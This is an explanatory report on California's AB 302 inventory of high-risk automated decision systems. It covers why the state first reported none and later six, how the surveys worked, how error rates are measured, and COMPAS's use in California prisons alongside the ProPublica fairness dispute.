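# California's Disclosure of High-Risk AI Systems It Had Not Reported

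## What the law requires and what the state reported

The California Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer systems, must report every year on the "high-risk" automated systems that state agencies use in decisions about people. Its first report, dated January 2025, listed none. The department had surveyed 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that answered had named a system (California Department of Technology, 2025). The second report, published on 12 June 2026, listed six systems in use. Three of them produce scores or recommendations about people in prison or on parole, two check university students' exams and essays for cheating, and one looks for fraud in claims for unemployment benefits.

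The news organization CalMatters questioned the state's count of zero in *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (28 May 2025), whose headline continued "despite ample evidence to the contrary". On 15 June 2026, it reported that the state had disclosed six such systems. Khari Johnson noted in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that agencies had run some of them for years, and that the prison system had used one, a commercial product called COMPAS, to score people for at least a decade. Much of the jump from zero to six therefore reflects a change in what agencies told the technology department rather than new software.

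The law behind both reports is Assembly Bill 302 (AB 302), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2023. It orders a survey and a report, but does not ban any system or set a standard for systems to meet. Two definitions, one nested inside the other, determine which systems belong in the report.

### The two definitions

The outer definition is that of an "automated decision system". Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), a program has to satisfy five conditions at once:

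1. It is a computational process.
2. It derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
3. It issues a "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
4. Someone uses that output to assist or replace human discretionary decision-making.
5. It materially affects natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies.

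The "or" in the second condition makes the definition wide. It covers machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from examples, but also a formula whose weights a statistician estimated decades ago. The third condition explicitly includes scores, which is why Deirdre Mulligan, who directs the Center for Law & Technology at UC Berkeley, told CalMatters that the state's count of zero surprised her, because tools that assign risk scores are everywhere. Because the fourth condition includes the word "assist", an agency cannot leave a system off the list merely because an employee signs the final decision.

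AB 302 also excludes firewalls, antivirus software, spam filters, tools that manage logins and access, calculators, databases, datasets and any "other compilation of data". Most of these are ordinary office software, but the last category is broader, and the Department of Rehabilitation has relied on it to withdraw a data-modeling system from the second report.

AB 302 defines high-risk systems as automated decision systems that assist or replace human discretionary decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect". It names six areas: criminal justice, health care, credit, employment, education, and housing or accommodations. The word "including" precedes the list, so the six are only examples. Two entries in the second report fall outside them. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment insurance, filed its fraud detection system under "unemployment insurance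 benefits", and a cannabis regulator's image analyzer appears under "regulatory compliance".

The phrase about legal or similarly significant effects closely resembles Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which the Senate's analysts quoted when they reviewed the bill. But Article 22 concerns decisions based *solely* on automated processing, while AB 302 also covers systems that only help a person decide. Agencies say that a person reviews the output or can depart from it for most of the systems on California's list, so a law worded like Article 22 might have covered few of them.

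Headlines about the two reports use the term "high-risk AI" loosely. Johnson's phrase in the body of the story, "AI-like systems", is more accurate than the headline. AB 302 also covers plain statistical scoring, such as the California Static Risk Assessment, a system on the list that turns a person's age, gender and criminal record into a risk level from 1 to 5. The Legislature added a definition of artificial intelligence through a separate bill, AB 2885, with effect from 1 January 2025. In *Section 11546.45.5* of the California Government Code (2024), where AB 302 now sits, the term means a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. The definition changes little for the inventory, because artificial intelligence is still only one of four possible origins for a covered system.

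### Who must report, what and when

AB 302 applies to every state office, department, division and bureau. It also covers the California State University, the Board of Parole Hearings, and the professional licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs. The courts, the Legislature, the University of California and most other state boards are exempt. Cities, counties and school districts do not have to report either. CalMatters pointed out that local governments often use AI in policing and criminal justice, and that teachers use it to grade papers.

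The duty covers systems that an agency has proposed or is developing or buying, as well as those already in use. For each one, the report must describe five things:

- the decision that the system makes or supports, and the intended benefit
- the alternatives to using it
- the results of any research on how well the system and the alternatives work
- the categories of data and personal information that go into it
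- the measures in place, "if any", against the risks, including inaccurate, biased or unfairly discriminatory decisions and breaches of cybersecurity

The words "any" and "if any" in AB 302 allow an agency that has done no research to comply by saying so. The Department of Cannabis Control came close to doing this, reporting only market research on image-analysis products. AB 302 mentions accuracy metrics, audits and procedures for contesting a decision only as examples of measures that an entry may describe. Agencies do not have to publish an error rate, and none of the entries in the second report contains one. AB 302 also does not require anyone to notify the people whom a system scores. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, of UCLA and Georgetown Law, write in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) that the state has no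 process for verifying an agency's answer and no penalty for a wrong one.

The technology department had to finish the inventory by 1 September 2024 and send a report on it to two legislative committees by 1 January 2025, and by the same date each year after that. The second report was due on 1 January 2026, but the Assembly's chief clerk recorded it in the California Legislature's *Appendix to Assembly Journal* (2026) with the date 11 June, more than five months late.

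The reporting duty lapses on 1 January 2029, the day that year's report would be due, so on a plain reading only the January 2027 and January 2028 deadlines remain. Senator Cabaldon tried to extend the duty to 2032 with SB 719. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *SB 719 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing that January, includes a statement of support from the senator's office. In it, the office cited the first report's count of zero high-risk systems and argued that lawmakers needed oversight because of the "imminent adoption" of such systems. Agencies had already adopted several, but the only count available to the committee was the reported zero.

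The extension never became law. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026) shows that legislators replaced the bill's whole text with rules on remote access to connected cars, and the bill passed in that form in June 2026. An earlier draft would have narrowed the inventory by exempting some systems that verify eligibility for social services.

### Where the law came from

Assemblymember Ward wrote AB 302, and the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group for racial and economic justice, was its sponsor, which in California means its chief outside backer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several other privacy and civil rights groups supported it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), a staff analysis for a July 2023 hearing, listed no known opposition, and the Assembly had already passed the bill 79 to 0. AB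 302, which required an inventory, could pass when more demanding proposals could not. A 2021 bill on oversight of high-risk systems in state purchasing became a bill on another subject, and a 2023 bill that would have required impact assessments and notice to the people affected stalled in committee.

Ward's statement in the analysis makes the state's later report of zero high-risk systems hard to believe. Ward wrote that state agencies were already using automated decision systems to detect fraud in unemployment and tax filings and to help with decisions in welfare services. The committee's staff expected high-risk systems to include those that determine eligibility for public benefits or predict recidivism (a return to crime). Ward and the staff thus both had in mind the kinds of system that agencies left out in 2024. Ward also wrote that the bill would require the technology department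 to set guidelines for identifying high-risk systems. The enacted text has no such requirement, and agencies have had to interpret the definitions themselves.

The analysis cited harms from other states as the reason to act. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud using a system that ran with minimal employee oversight, and many of them had to pay heavy fines. Fewer than 8 percent of the charges that people appealed were upheld. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to assign Medicaid benefits, and an estimated 19 percent of beneficiaries wrongly lost some services, such as home care and nursing visits. They could not effectively challenge the cuts because they could not find out which information had led to them. A lawsuit eventually exposed design flaws, coding mistakes and wrong calculations.

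Programmers incorrectly translated policy rules into code for CalWIN, a California system for administering food, cash and medical benefits. The errors led to improper terminations of benefits, including the denial of Medicaid to foster children. AB 302 may not cover such errors, since hand-written eligibility rules need not derive from statistics or machine learning.

### The eight entries

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, lists eight systems from four agencies. Six are in use, one is in development, and a university campus tried out the other in 2025 and dropped it that October. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation (the corrections department) runs the state's prisons and parole.

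| Agency | System | Status | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections department | COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) | In use | People in prison |
| Corrections department | California Static Risk Assessment | In use | People in prison |
| Corrections department | Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | In use | People on parole |
| California State University | Proctorio (exam monitoring) | In use | Students |
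| California State University | Turnitin AI writing detection | In use | Students |
| Employment department | Thomson Reuters Unemployment Insurance Fraud Detect | In use | People claiming unemployment insurance |
| Department of Cannabis Control | Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | In development | Business owners |
| California State University | Customized GPT (a language model) for reviewing job applications | Discontinued trial | Job applicants |

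The entries identify the groups affected but not how many people are in them. AB 302 does not require a headcount, so readers cannot tell from the list alone which of these systems affects the most people.

### How to measure a system's errors

Several of the listed systems produce a risk score, which is a number or category that ranks people by the estimated chance of some event, such as a new arrest or a fraudulent claim. An agency then typically picks a cutoff and treats everyone above it differently. Some of those people will not have the trait the agency is looking for, and there are two common ways to count them.

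The false positive rate is the share flagged among the people who do *not* have the trait: of all honest claimants, how many does the system flag? The share of false alerts starts from the people flagged: of all flagged claimants, how many are honest? The same wrongly flagged people are in the numerator both times, but the denominators differ, and the results can be wildly different. What connects them is the base rate, which is how common the trait is in the whole group before anyone computes a score. If $b$ is the base rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $d$ the share of real cases that the system catches, then

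$$\text{share of false alerts} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + d\,b}$$

In a hypothetical case, an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, and its system catches 90 percent of the fraud with a false positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so about 85 percent of its alerts are false. If 20 percent of the claims were fraudulent instead, the same system would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 400 honest ones. Only about 18 percent of its alerts would then be false, though a vendor could truthfully advertise the same 5 percent false positive rate in both cases.

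In Michigan, more than 92 percent of the charges that people appealed did not stand. The share of false alerts among all charges may be lower, because wrongly accused people may be more likely to appeal. Calculating the false positive rate would also require the number of honest claimants the system did not flag, which is unknown.

Finding any of these numbers requires a validation study, which compares people's scores with what later happened to them. The first report takes its definition of validity from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, which ties validity to evidence about a specific intended use. A score that predicts new arrests reasonably well may therefore still be useless for choosing a treatment program. The California Static Risk Assessment predicts a felony arrest within three years of release to parole, but an arrest is not the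 same as a crime, because police arrest some people who did nothing and miss others who committed crimes.

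## How the two surveys were done and why the first found nothing

The technology department compiled both reports by asking agencies which of their systems were high-risk. Neither report describes the department inspecting software, contracts or case files. The quality of the inventory therefore depended on how agencies understood the question and what the department did with their answers.

### The first survey

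For the first survey, the California Department of Technology drew up a list of 204 bodies and emailed instructions to the executives in charge of their computer systems. According to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the entry form included the legal definition of a high-risk system. Staff sent weekly reminders until the deadline of 30 August 2024 and one more after it.

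Of the 204 bodies, 198 (97 percent) answered: 140 executive departments, 19 constitutional offices, 22 parts of California State University and 17 independent bodies. One passage of the report gives the total as 197, which looks like a mistake because these subtotals add up to 198. The six that did not answer were the Secretary of State, two university campuses (San Marcos and East Bay), a summer school for the arts, an advisory board on historical records and a commission on construction cost accounting.

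The six missing responses cannot explain the result, because the corrections department and the employment department both answered. The high response rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the list counts the corrections department and the Baldwin Hills Conservancy as one body each, and most of the bodies on it probably have nothing to report. All eight systems in the second report came from four agencies. If those four give wrong answers, a survey can get responses from nearly every body on the list and still miss all eight systems.

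Speaking of state agencies, Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters in 2025, "I only know what they report back up to us." He said his department did not know whether or how an agency used a product, even when the agency had a contract for it. When CalMatters asked whether the algorithms at the corrections and employment departments qualified as high-risk, he replied that it was up to agencies to interpret the law.

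According to Porat, the survey could show only that no agency had *reported* a high-risk system. The first report's conclusion is worded that way, but its executive summary states that the inventory "revealed no high-risk ADS [automated decision systems] being used by State agencies," which the department had no way of knowing.

After the first report came out, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson filed a public records request for the data behind it. The state sent them a single spreadsheet. By their account, one column was labeled "Is ADS used", and the entry for every agency was "no". They found no evidence that the technology department had inquired further. A bare "no" doesn't show whether an agency searched its systems and found nothing, never looked, or knew it had a scoring system and decided it was not high-risk.

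The rest of the first report is mostly general advice on the benefits and risks of automated decision systems. In that advice, the technology department gave fraud detection as an example of a good use for the systems' predictive capabilities. The employment department had bought a fraud-scoring tool several years earlier, but it was among the agencies that had reported nothing.

### What legislators already knew

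Anyone who had followed the bill had reason to doubt the answers. In March 2023, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), their analysis of the bill, that the corrections department "currently uses COMPAS". They included it in a list of ways in which governments use automated decision systems. The committee is one of the two that receive the yearly report, and less than two years later it received an inventory that listed no systems.

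That same year, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee and Assemblymember Ward had likewise pointed to recidivism prediction and unemployment fraud detection.

The evidence that the 2024 answers were wrong is stronger for some agencies than for others. It is solid for the corrections department, which had used COMPAS for at least a decade, as Johnson reported, and whose entry in the second report cites a state regulation as requiring the tool. The employment department's "no" was probably wrong too, but the known use of its tool dates from 2020, and in 2025 the department refused to tell CalMatters whether the tool was still running. The second report gives no start dates for the university's exam monitor and AI-writing detector, so the inventory alone does not show whether the campuses answered correctly in 2024.

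### The second survey

The number of bodies surveyed fell from 204 in 2024 to 182 in 2025 because the technology department changed how it counted California State University. In 2024, it listed the university 24 times, once for each of 23 campuses and once for the chancellor's office. In 2025, it listed the university once. It also added the California Privacy Protection Agency, bringing the total to $204 - 23 + 1 = 182$.

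| | First survey (2024) | Second survey (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies on the list | 204 | 182 |
| Answers received | 198 | 175 |
| Bodies without an answer of their own | 6, no reply | 7, with an exception |
| Entries for California State University | 24 | 1 |
| Agencies with a system in the final inventory | 0 | 4 |
| Agencies that named systems and withdrew them all | 0 | 6 |
| Follow-up with agencies that named a system | No agency named one | Questions and meetings |
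| Follow-up on the substance of a "no" | None described | None described |

The California Department of Technology explained each of the seven exceptions. Parent bodies had answered for four of them. The Department of General Services, for instance, included the Office of Administrative Hearings in its response. The Historical Records Advisory Board was no longer active, which may also be why it had not replied in 2024. Visit California, which promotes tourism, turned out not to be a state agency. The State Compensation Insurance Fund, a public insurer for workplace injuries, cited a clause that exempts it from the chapter of the Government Code containing AB 302. Visit California and the insurer had both answered the first survey.

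Because the university is counted once, its campuses have to do part of the work. San José State University's *Autonomous Decision Systems*, a web page for its staff, tells anyone who uses or plans to use such a system to contact a campus security address and fill out a form for the university-wide inventory. The page describes an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces human discretionary decisions. That is broader than AB 302's definition, so it should bring in more reports. But this works only if people who use exam monitors or résumé screeners think of them as decision systems and send the email. At least one campus-level project, a discontinued trial of a language model for reviewing job applications, reached the final list.

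The technology department also let agencies that had missed a system file a supplemental response after the deadline. This was the only formal way to change a "no" to a "yes", and the department did not report how many agencies used it.

### Four questions for the agencies that said yes

When an agency did name a system, the technology department checked that the submission was complete and then prepared follow-up questions. It used four criteria, here in plainer words:

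1. Are the automated decision features switched on or in use?
2. Does the system materially affect natural persons in a legal or similarly significant way?
3. Which areas of life does it affect, such as housing, education or criminal justice?
4. Does it produce a simplified output for an immediate decision, or a more complex output that feeds a wider review before anyone decides?

The department then met with agencies to confirm their answers. It added the confirmed systems to the inventory. If an agency decided its system did not meet the definition after all, the department explained how to amend the submission.

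The technology department said the four criteria came from the language of AB 302, but the fourth is narrower than the law, which does not require the decision to be immediate. A strict reading of that criterion could exclude the employment department's fraud tool, because that department describes the tool's output as one of many factors it considers. The tool is on the list anyway, so nobody can have applied the criterion strictly. An agency that wanted to withdraw a system could still cite the criterion as a reason.

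Ten agencies put forward 15 systems. Six withdrew seven systems, and the other four kept eight. The reasons for the withdrawals vary in quality, and some of the systems, such as a cybersecurity monitor, were never plausible candidates.

The department does all of this checking only after an agency answers "yes". About 165 agencies answered "no", and the department describes no interviews with any of them. It answered agencies' questions during the survey, but an agency that was confident in a wrong answer would have had no reason to ask.

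Johnson wrote that the technology department attributed the rise from zero to six to a more thorough evaluation of responses, including meetings with agencies. The second report describes the meetings but does not explicitly say that they raised the count. They seem unlikely to explain most of the increase, because an agency got a meeting for having already named a system. At most, a meeting about one system could have prompted the same agency to mention another. The corrections department, for example, listed three, though the report does not indicate that any of them came up this way.

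### What such a check can catch

Interviews of this kind are a good way to find systems that do not belong on the list, because they can show that a feature is disabled, that an output concerns traffic rather than people, or that a form describes a product inaccurately. They can also improve the remaining entries.

The department's procedure cannot find a system at an agency that named none, because it ends when the agency answers "no". An agency may give that answer wrongly because it misread the law, because its technology office does not know that a vendor has added a scoring feature to software the agency already owns, or because it is keeping quiet on purpose. The 15 submissions and eight surviving entries therefore give a rough idea of how often agencies over-reported, but no estimate of how often they under-reported, which was the problem with the first survey.

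A modest check on the negative answers would have been feasible. Suppose that 16 of the 165 agencies that answered "no" really had a reportable system. If the department had picked 30 of the 165 at random and questioned them closely enough to recognize any such system, the probability of finding at least one would have been

$$1 - \binom{149}{30} \Big/ \binom{165}{30} \approx 0.97$$

Here 149 is the number of agencies whose "no" was correct, and the fraction is the chance that all 30 picks come from that group. If only five agencies had given a wrong answer, the probability would fall to about 0.64. A random sample is also inefficient, because the department could have started with the agencies that run prisons, pay benefits or license workers, and skipped the conservancies. Porat was right that a contract does not prove that an agency uses a product, but the department could still use contracts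 to decide whom to ask.

Careful questioning can fail too, if nobody in the room knows how staff use the output or if an agency is determined to hide a system. But an agency is much less likely to accidentally give a wrong answer to a specific question ("Do you use COMPAS?") than to a general one about "high-risk automated decision systems".

### What the state wrote about its earlier answer

The second report does not correct the first. The earlier result comes up only in the conclusion, where the California Department of Technology called this the second report in the series and "the first report with identified high-risk ADS". The department did not mention that the corrections department had answered "no" the year before, or explain why the first report omitted a tool that state regulations require. The entries also have no start dates. A legislator who read only the second report could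 easily conclude that agencies had adopted six systems in a year.

### Three explanations

The most charitable explanation is that agencies misread the definition, and there is decent evidence for it. The law's terms are abstract, and the California Department of Technology did little to make them concrete. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guidance page for the survey, tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to contact their own legal counsel. It also warns them that a "high-risk" automated decision system is different from "high-risk" generative AI, which has a separate state form, and an official could easily confuse the two.

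The same page gives three examples: a tool that recommends approving or denying benefits, one that ranks job applications, and a statistical model that helps police identify suspects. All three are clear cases in which staff rely directly on the output. None resembles a prison needs assessment or a fraud score that prompts a request for more documents, where several human steps may follow. The page is undated, so agencies may not have had even these examples in 2024.

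The second survey shows that agencies find the definition confusing, since six initially reported systems that they later decided were outside it. The emails also went to heads of information technology, but counselors, parole agents and claims staff are better placed to know whether a score influences a decision. Porat's problem of knowing about a contract but not how the system is used could therefore exist within a single agency too.

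Still, independent misreadings of the form don't easily explain an answer of exactly zero. If four agencies had something to report and each had an even chance of recognizing it, all four would miss it only one time in sixteen. Unanimous "no" answers would be much more likely if the errors had a shared cause, such as an unclear form or a common belief that a tool doesn't count if a person makes the final decision (despite the word "assist" on the form).

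*"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, emphasizes weak follow-up as the explanation. It describes the survey as an ad hoc poll of officials "through two successive emails" and blames a shortage of technical staff in state government. The first report describes more emails than that, with weekly reminders. But the reminders were for agencies that had not answered, and an agency that wrongly answered "no" had done all that the department wanted from it.

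The argument about technical staff is less convincing for this failure. Siegel Singh writes that a simple Google search is enough to dispute the state's answer. Asking the corrections department about a tool named in its own regulations takes little expertise, unlike judging whether a risk score is accurate. Her comparison with the federal government also shows that more support does not guarantee a complete list, because federal agencies received guidance for their AI inventories and many still failed at first to disclose all their uses.

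Weak follow-up explains why wrong answers went uncorrected, but not why agencies gave them. Some critics suspect that agencies were reluctant to disclose their systems. Agencies had an incentive to answer "no" because the department requires a separate submission for each high-risk system, with details of research, alternatives and safeguards, but requires nothing further after a "no". The employment department has also been reluctant to discuss its fraud tool, saying that details could help criminals.

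That is a reason to withhold the rules that trigger an alert, but a poor reason to leave the tool out of an inventory. The guidance page tells agencies that the state generally treats their submissions as confidential, except for what the law requires in the report. The department's entry in the second report names the tool and its vendor without giving the scoring rules. The corrections department had even less reason to conceal its use of COMPAS, which was already public. No document found so far shows an official knowingly giving a false answer.

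The corrections department probably read the survey carelessly or too narrowly. The employment department may have been reluctant to report, but this is unproven. The technology department accepted a "no" from both, though a single question might have changed either answer.

Publicity may have changed the answers as much as the new procedure did. CalMatters named the corrections and employment departments in a May 2025 article, and both then reported systems in the second survey. But publicity cannot explain all the new disclosures, because the university and the cannabis regulator also reported systems, and the article had not mentioned them as users of unreported systems.

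### The case for leaving the judgment to agencies

The technology department defends its reliance on agencies by citing what it calls a "federated governance model", in which it offers guidance but each agency decides, through its own information officer, what to submit or amend.

There is a reasonable argument for this. Whether a system is high-risk under AB 302 depends on how people use it, and the same software can rank individuals in one office and produce background statistics in another. The agency that runs the program is best placed to know how the software is used. It also has its own lawyers and must defend its decisions if someone challenges them in court. AB 302 gives the technology department no express power to search an agency's systems or punish a false answer.

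But AB 302 orders the technology department, not the agencies, to conduct a "comprehensive inventory" in coordination with other bodies it considers appropriate. Nothing in that wording prevents the department from questioning an agency's "no". Agencies can supply the facts about use while the department checks whether their conclusions follow. The department has already done this for the seven withdrawn systems, where it wrote that it agreed with the agencies' decisions.

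## COMPAS, the prison needs assessment

COMPAS is the best-known of the six systems in use, mainly because of a 2016 dispute over whether its recidivism scores were unfair to Black defendants in Florida. The corrections department reported it for a different purpose, assessing what kind of rehabilitation program a person in prison needs. The two uses are easy to confuse, but COMPAS has a separate set of scales for each.

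### From interview to program

A staff member asks the person 74 questions, and the software uses the answers to rate the person's level of need in six categories. The corrections department's entry in the California Department of Technology inventory lists these as substance abuse, antisocial personality or temperament, antisocial cognition (ways of thinking that excuse crime), finances after release, employment or school, and unstable housing after release. Criminologists call these "criminogenic needs", meaning problems associated with crime that a program might change, unlike a person's age or past convictions.

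The second report doesn't explain how 74 answers become six levels. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, described the general method in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Each needs scale combines the answers to a handful of questions (ten for substance abuse) into a total. The software compares that total with those of a norm group, a reference sample of people in the criminal justice system, and reports a decile from 1 (the lowest tenth of the group) to 10 (the highest). The national norm group consisted of 7,381 people whom agencies assessed in 2004 and 2005.

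A "high" need is therefore a comparison with other people rather than a diagnosis, and it depends on the chosen cutoffs. On the substance abuse scale, the lowest total was 10. A total of 11 fell in decile 3, which Northpointe labeled "probable", and a total of 13, about the average for the norm group, fell in decile 5, which was already "highly probable". For criminal thinking, the top label began only at decile 8. These were Northpointe's cutoffs in 2012. California may use different ones, but the second report doesn't give any.

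The software uses these levels to recommend a case plan. For example, a high score for substance abuse or "criminal thinking" triggers a referral to a residential recovery program or to cognitive behavioral treatment (classes meant to change habits of thought and behavior). Counselors and parole agents also use the plan to find job training and transitional housing for people leaving prison. Staff may override the suggested services based on their own judgment or department policy.

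Prison staff consider COMPAS results and a second score when deciding who gets into a class. According to the California State Auditor's *California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2019), counselors assess new arrivals at a reception center. After the transfer to a regular prison, a classification committee considers the results and can put the person on a waiting list. Priority goes to people who have both a moderate or high need and a moderate or high score on the California Static Risk Assessment. People in prison can earn credits toward early release by taking part in programs, so a needs score that is too low can keep someone in prison longer.

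### In use since 2006

California has used COMPAS for about twice as long as the "at least a decade" that Johnson reported. The California State Auditor's *Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2011) dates the purchase to 2005 and the first use to March 2006, when parole staff began assessing people within 240 days of their release. Four reception centers began using it in June 2007, the other eight in June 2008, and counselors inside the prisons in March 2011. The corrections department had been using COMPAS for more than 18 years when it answered "no" to the technology department's first survey in 2024.

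For the first part of that period, COMPAS had little influence on decisions. In 2011, the California State Auditor interviewed staff from eight of the 12 reception centers and found that where people were sent depended mostly on security level and free beds. The assessment could identify five needs, but the prisons had programs for only two of them. In February 2011, nearly 2,600 people close to release had a moderate or high need for substance abuse treatment, but only 800 of them were in the treatment program. The program also included 740 people with no COMPAS assessment and 310 with a low need, so fewer than half of its participants had a score that supported their placement. One parole agent ignored the assessments because he knew the local services better.

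The auditor recommended suspending COMPAS until the department wrote rules for its use and a plan to measure its effect on recidivism. The department refused to suspend it, arguing that it would lose five years of training and momentum, but adopted emergency rules in May 2012. The department describes the permanent rules in the California State Auditor's *Report 2010-124 Recommendation 1 Responses*. These rules, section 3375.6 of the department's regulations, took effect in early 2013 and require classification committees to consider the needs results when they place people in programs. The equivalent rules for parole were still unfinished in November 2017.

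By 2024, the department's regulations required committees to take COMPAS into account, so an official could no longer plausibly argue, as one could have in 2011, that it did not really assist anyone's decision.

### Two kinds of scale

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* distinguishes risk scales, which predict new offenses, from needs scales, which describe a person's problems to help plan treatment. The two main risk scales, for general and violent recidivism, each come from an equation that weights factors including age and criminal history. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study of a New Mexico jail, notes that Northpointe has published which factors enter the equations but not their weights.

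Johnson described California's use of COMPAS as assigning "recidivism scores to inmates", which fits the early years better than the present. The department originally planned to measure both risk and needs with COMPAS, and the version that parole staff started using in 2006 covered both. But nobody had tested the risk part on California's prison population. Instead of testing it, the department built its own score from criminal records, the California Static Risk Assessment, and began using it in February 2009. Since then, COMPAS has officially been used to measure needs and the static score to predict reoffending.

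The department's own entry in the second report makes this less clear. According to the entry, COMPAS identifies "High Risk" individuals whom the state can assign to parole agents with specialized caseloads. The entry also describes an override that adjusts a person's "risk level", for example when a very old crime has raised the score. An old crime would be a strange reason for a high score on drug use or housing, so perhaps the department still uses some of the risk output, or perhaps whoever wrote the entry borrowed from a general description of the product. The technology department could have asked about this when it met with the agency about its submission, but the published entry doesn't resolve the question.

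### The Broward County dispute

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, studied the risk scales. Its reporters obtained pretrial COMPAS scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) explains that they matched the scores with criminal records and checked who faced a new charge within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 (medium or high) as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The main comparison covered 7,214 defendants.

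| In ProPublica's data, any new offense | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom the score missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The second and third rows made the story famous. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score. ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for criminal history, later offenses, age and gender. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score for any future crime, and 77 percent more likely for violent crime.

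Northpointe rejected the analysis, and three of its researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, published a technical reply in July 2016. They relied on the last row of the table, which shows that about six in ten people with a medium or high score reoffended, whether they were Black or white. They argued that the score was not biased because it meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and that the unequal false positive rates came from the groups' different rates of reoffending.

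Researchers outside the company also defended the tool. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalyzed the Broward data using the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a score ranks people. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They found values of about 0.7 for both races. These results are fair evidence against the claim that COMPAS ranks Black defendants less accurately, but they don't refute ProPublica's main finding, because a score can rank two groups equally well and still produce very different false positive rates at the same cutoff.

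Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica's data contained a mistake. The reporters had dropped people without a full two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept such people if they had. This inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from about 36 percent to about 45 percent. The table's base rates and its shares of flagged people who reoffended are therefore too high. The false positive rates hardly change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the reporters had handled that group correctly, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

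### Why the two standards conflict

Both sides did their sums correctly, and the formula for the share of false alerts shows how that is possible. With $b$ for the base rate, $f$ for the false positive rate, $d$ for the share of real cases caught and $s$ for the share of false alerts, it rearranges to

$$f = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot d$$

Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates of reoffending, 50 percent and 30 percent. In both groups, 60 percent of flagged people reoffend ($s = 0.4$), so the score behaves identically in the sense Northpointe cared about. It also misses 40 percent of reoffenders in each group ($d = 0.6$).

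In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Since these 300 must make up 60 percent of all flagged people, the score must flag 500 in total, including 200 who do not reoffend. This group has 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the score flags 180 of them. It must therefore flag 300 in total, including 120 who do not reoffend. This group has 700 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17 percent.

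Better questions cannot fix this while the other two rates stay the same. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship to prove the general result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups reoffend at different rates, and the same share of flagged people reoffends in each, an imperfect score cannot have the same false positive rate in both groups and also miss the same share of reoffenders in both.

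Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for scores that are probabilities rather than yes-or-no flags. They began with calibration, which requires that of the people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent do reoffend, in each group separately. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate. If reoffenders have an average score of $y$ and everyone else has an average of $x$, then

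$$b\,y + (1-b)\,x = b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{b}{1-b}(1-y)$$

A further requirement is that $x$ and $y$ be the same in both groups, so that reoffenders get the same average score regardless of group, and so do non-reoffenders. If the groups have different base rates, the equation can hold for both groups only if $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. That would require perfect prediction, which real scores don't come close to.

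The choice between the two standards depends on values. A judge deciding how seriously to take a high score would care about Northpointe's, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend would care about ProPublica's, which concerns the chance of getting a high score anyway. The proofs also take the base rates as given. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while exaggerating the difference in crime.

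### What carries over to California

The Florida percentages do not apply to California's prisons, because they come from different scales, used on people who were awaiting trial rather than serving a prison sentence. The 45 percent false positive rate for Black people is one of these Florida figures, and nobody measured it in California's prisons.

A high risk score can also count against a defendant when a court decides about release or sentencing, whereas a high needs score in a California prison helps a person get into a class, and with it a chance at credits toward early release. For the person in prison, the worse error may therefore be a false negative, such as a low score for someone with a serious drug problem. This is less clear on parole if staff use COMPAS to decide on closer supervision, as parts of the department's entry suggest.

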